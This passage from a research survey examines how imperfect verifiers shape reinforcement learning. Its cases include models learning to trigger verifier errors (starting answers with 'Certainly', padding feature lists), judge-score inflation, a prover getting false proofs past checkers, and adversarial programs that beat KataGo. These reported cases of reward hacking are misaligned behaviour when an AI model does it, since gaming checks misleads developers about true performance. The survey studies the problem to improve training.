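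In theory, training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model should make all accepted answers more likely but leave the ratio between right and wrong ones unchanged. In practice, the ratio changed because the model uses the same weights for every problem. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, the wrong share of accepted answers fell from about 13% to 2.5%, since training on the other problems kept penalising that answer. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share ended at 16% on average, although it ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. True accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second, even though the verifier accepted the same number of wrong answers in both.

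Two repairs to the verifier removed the same number of errors but led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points. Li and colleagues recommend that repairs cover the mistakes a model repeats across problems. Their model has only about 100,000 parameters, and whether training raised or lowered the share of wrong answers also depended on the learning rate, so the 38-point gap can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in large models.

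### Random errors in reinforcement learning

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) separates how noisy rewards affect the speed of learning from how they affect final performance. If errors are random, the central quantity is J = 1 − a − r, where a is the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts and r is the share of correct answers it rejects. A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones has a J of 0.7. Correct answers then earn more than wrong ones on average, but the difference is only 70% of what a perfect verifier would give. According to *Checking the Checkers*, theory predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when it is zero and collapse when it is negative.

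Training can tolerate a lot of such noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs and randomly corrupted the rewards. Performance stayed within one percentage point of clean training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. They warn that these figures don't establish a general threshold. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, in the same line of experiments, flipping the rewards of 10% of individual samples, instead of whole groups, lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

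False accepts usually do more damage than false rejections at the same rate. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks. The average fell to 47.8% with 10% false rejections and to 46.8% with 10% false accepts. However, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on grade-school problems in which false rejections did more harm.

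Developers can correct for a verifier's random errors if they know the error rates. They subtract the false-acceptance rate from the verifier's reward of 1 or 0, then divide by one minus the sum of the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates. The result has the same average as the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an unbiased correction of this kind and another that needs only the false-rejection rate. But if the model learns to trigger a particular error, the rate changes during training and a correction based on the old rate no longer works.

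### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of this kind in an exact verifier for decimal sums. In one experiment, the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word, kept most of its correct reasoning and stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write code and finish with an arbitrary number. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the model's accuracy was then 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training without planted errors.

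The damage depended on how often the model already used the trigger and how much reward it gained by using it. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small. The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. The collapse could start from a very low error rate, because training made outputs with the trigger more common.

Removing some false accepts can make the result worse. When the verifier accepted wrong answers close to the correct one on either side, almost every answer earned a reward within about 50 steps and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues found that accepting them on only one side could cause a collapse, even though the error rate was lower. A one-sided error probably rewards the model for shifting its answers away from the correct one, whereas an equal margin on both sides doesn't favor either direction.

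Arunkumar and colleagues come closest to measuring how much exploitation an exact oracle prevents. Their model names the features of a request that led a computer system's access rules to allow or block it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features matter. They scored every answer this way during training, even when a flawed verifier supplied the reward.

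One flawed verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. Naming extra features never lowered the reward, so the model padded its answers, in one case naming eight features where three mattered. The model's reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs trained on the true score instead reached 0.838 and 0.905. The flawed verifier did damage in all ten replication runs, clearly so by statistical tests in seven, but the size of the damage varied too much to generalise. A language-model judge did no measurable harm in this task, so using a learned scorer does not always lead to exploitation.

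A verifier can also be very leaky without the leak growing. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained one group of small coding models with a benchmark's own tests, roughly three per task, and another with about a hundred extra tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the two groups differed by only 0.20 points. Zhang audited all 2,821 false accepts in the main experiment and judged nearly half to be real bugs. The rest came from problems with the stricter tests or other ambiguities.

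The false-accept rate did not grow over 400 training steps, or in a follow-up twice as long. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have selected existing mistakes without teaching new ones. Sampling 16 solutions per task before training predicted fairly well which tasks would produce false accepts (rank correlation 0.80). Developers could therefore use a small audit to decide which tasks most need a better check. Larger models trained for longer may still learn to exploit weak tests in ways these did not.

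Better learned judges also reduce exploitation, at least for a while. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to answer medical and science questions using rewards from either a weak or a strong judge. The weak judge agreed with a reference panel of other models on 76–82% of cases, and the strong judge on 92%. With the weak judge, the judge's scores rose far faster than the panel's. With the strong judge, the scores stayed close, but the panel still rejected 15–28% of the newly credited points. The panel also consists of learned scorers, so any error it shared with the judge would go unnoticed.

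### Programs trained to beat Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns from the results of games against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, so the result of each game anchors its training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs only to beat KataGo, to test what such an anchor leaves uncorrected.

These adversaries learned from random weights by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could query its network during their tree search to predict its replies, but could not see its weights. In an early experiment, an adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

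The researchers then added a rule that KataGo could pass only when all its remaining legal moves lay in territory that was already safe, by a criterion related to Benson's algorithm. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. But a new adversary trained against the defended program found a weakness that the rule didn't cover.

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually rates its winning chances above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time.

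KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked the retrained versions and tested two further defences. In the first, they repeatedly trained an adversary and retrained KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's usual neural network with a vision transformer to test whether the network design caused the weakness.

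The table gives the adversaries' win rates. A visit is one simulation of KataGo's tree search. Tseng and colleagues put the December 2023 version's threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, their organisation's summary of the work.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
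| KataGo, 2022 | ring | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Retrained, May 2023 | adapted ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Retrained, May 2023 | adapted ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Retrained, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Retrained, December 2023 | new ring variant | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retrained, December 2023 | new ring variant | 65,536 | 27% |
| Retrained, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
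| After nine rounds of defence | newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence | newly trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked well against attacks it had already faced but failed against a new adversary. The retrained networks did not learn a general rule about rings, even though a person can explain the defence to a beginner. Some attacks also needed little computation. The adversary that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computation that went into the program it beat.

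The training games were scored correctly whenever a ring was captured, but they contained too few such positions for the network to learn from. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play made the program less likely to explore them. In a game against the adversary, the exact result comes only after the losing move has been played. An anchor at the end of the game therefore covers almost none of the program's move choices, except where the search can play a line out to the end.

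### What more search repaired

More search helped against every attack that the table lists at two visit counts. In the most successful case, eight times as many visits cut the adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%. Search can correct the network when it reaches the capture, because the captured stones leave the board and the position becomes easier to judge. Attacks also take more computation to train against a program that searches more. Raising the defended program's search from 256 to 1,024 visits slightly more than quadrupled the computation the adversary needed.

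But search did not fully prevent exploitation. The original adversary still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

Fluri and colleagues found a similar pattern in chess. With eight times as much search, Leela contradicted itself only 3 to 6.6 times less often. When they looked for bad positions with a genetic algorithm instead of sampling at random, they found up to nine times as many contradictions, so an attacker's effort can cancel much of the gain from extra search.

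Search can also hide the errors that remain in a value network. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained an AlphaZero-style program on noughts and crosses, a game small enough to check completely. The program played perfectly, but its value network confidently rated some won positions as lost. The errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training.

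### The three anchors compared

| | Rollouts | Tablebases | Proof checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a verdict certifies | one policy reached this result from here | the result under perfect play and the table's rules | the formal statement follows from the axioms |
| Coverage | any position a program can play out, or any problem with a known answer | chess positions with up to seven pieces, and some with eight | any claim that somebody can formalise and prove or refute |
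| Remaining error | missed replies, wrong steps that still succeed, sampling noise | differences in the rules; outside the tables, all of the scorer's errors | unfaithful statements and software faults |
| Evidence under deliberate attack | indirect: adversaries beat Go programs trained on finished games | apparently no direct test; players can avoid the covered positions | a trained prover got false proofs past a text filter, and a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed two kernels |

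Proof checkers have the worst record in the last row partly because people and models have attacked them the most. Hardly anyone gains by attacking a tablebase, so the lack of a known exploit is weaker evidence that tablebases are secure. Still, a finished tablebase has a fixed set of entries that researchers can check for consistency, while a proof checker has to process new input written by the optimiser.

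A larger search gives mistakes more chances to get past rollouts and translated reasoning steps, but it does not make a tablebase entry, or a sound kernel's verdict on a reviewed statement, less reliable.

For a reviewed statement, the remaining risk is b, the chance of a software fault. A figure such as one in a million makes sense for accidental errors, but not for an exploit a model has learned. Before the model finds the exploit, it may produce no false accepts. Afterwards, the model can use it in every proof, and f for those attempts is close to 1 until someone fixes the fault. The DeepSeek prover used such an exploit on many PutnamBench problems.
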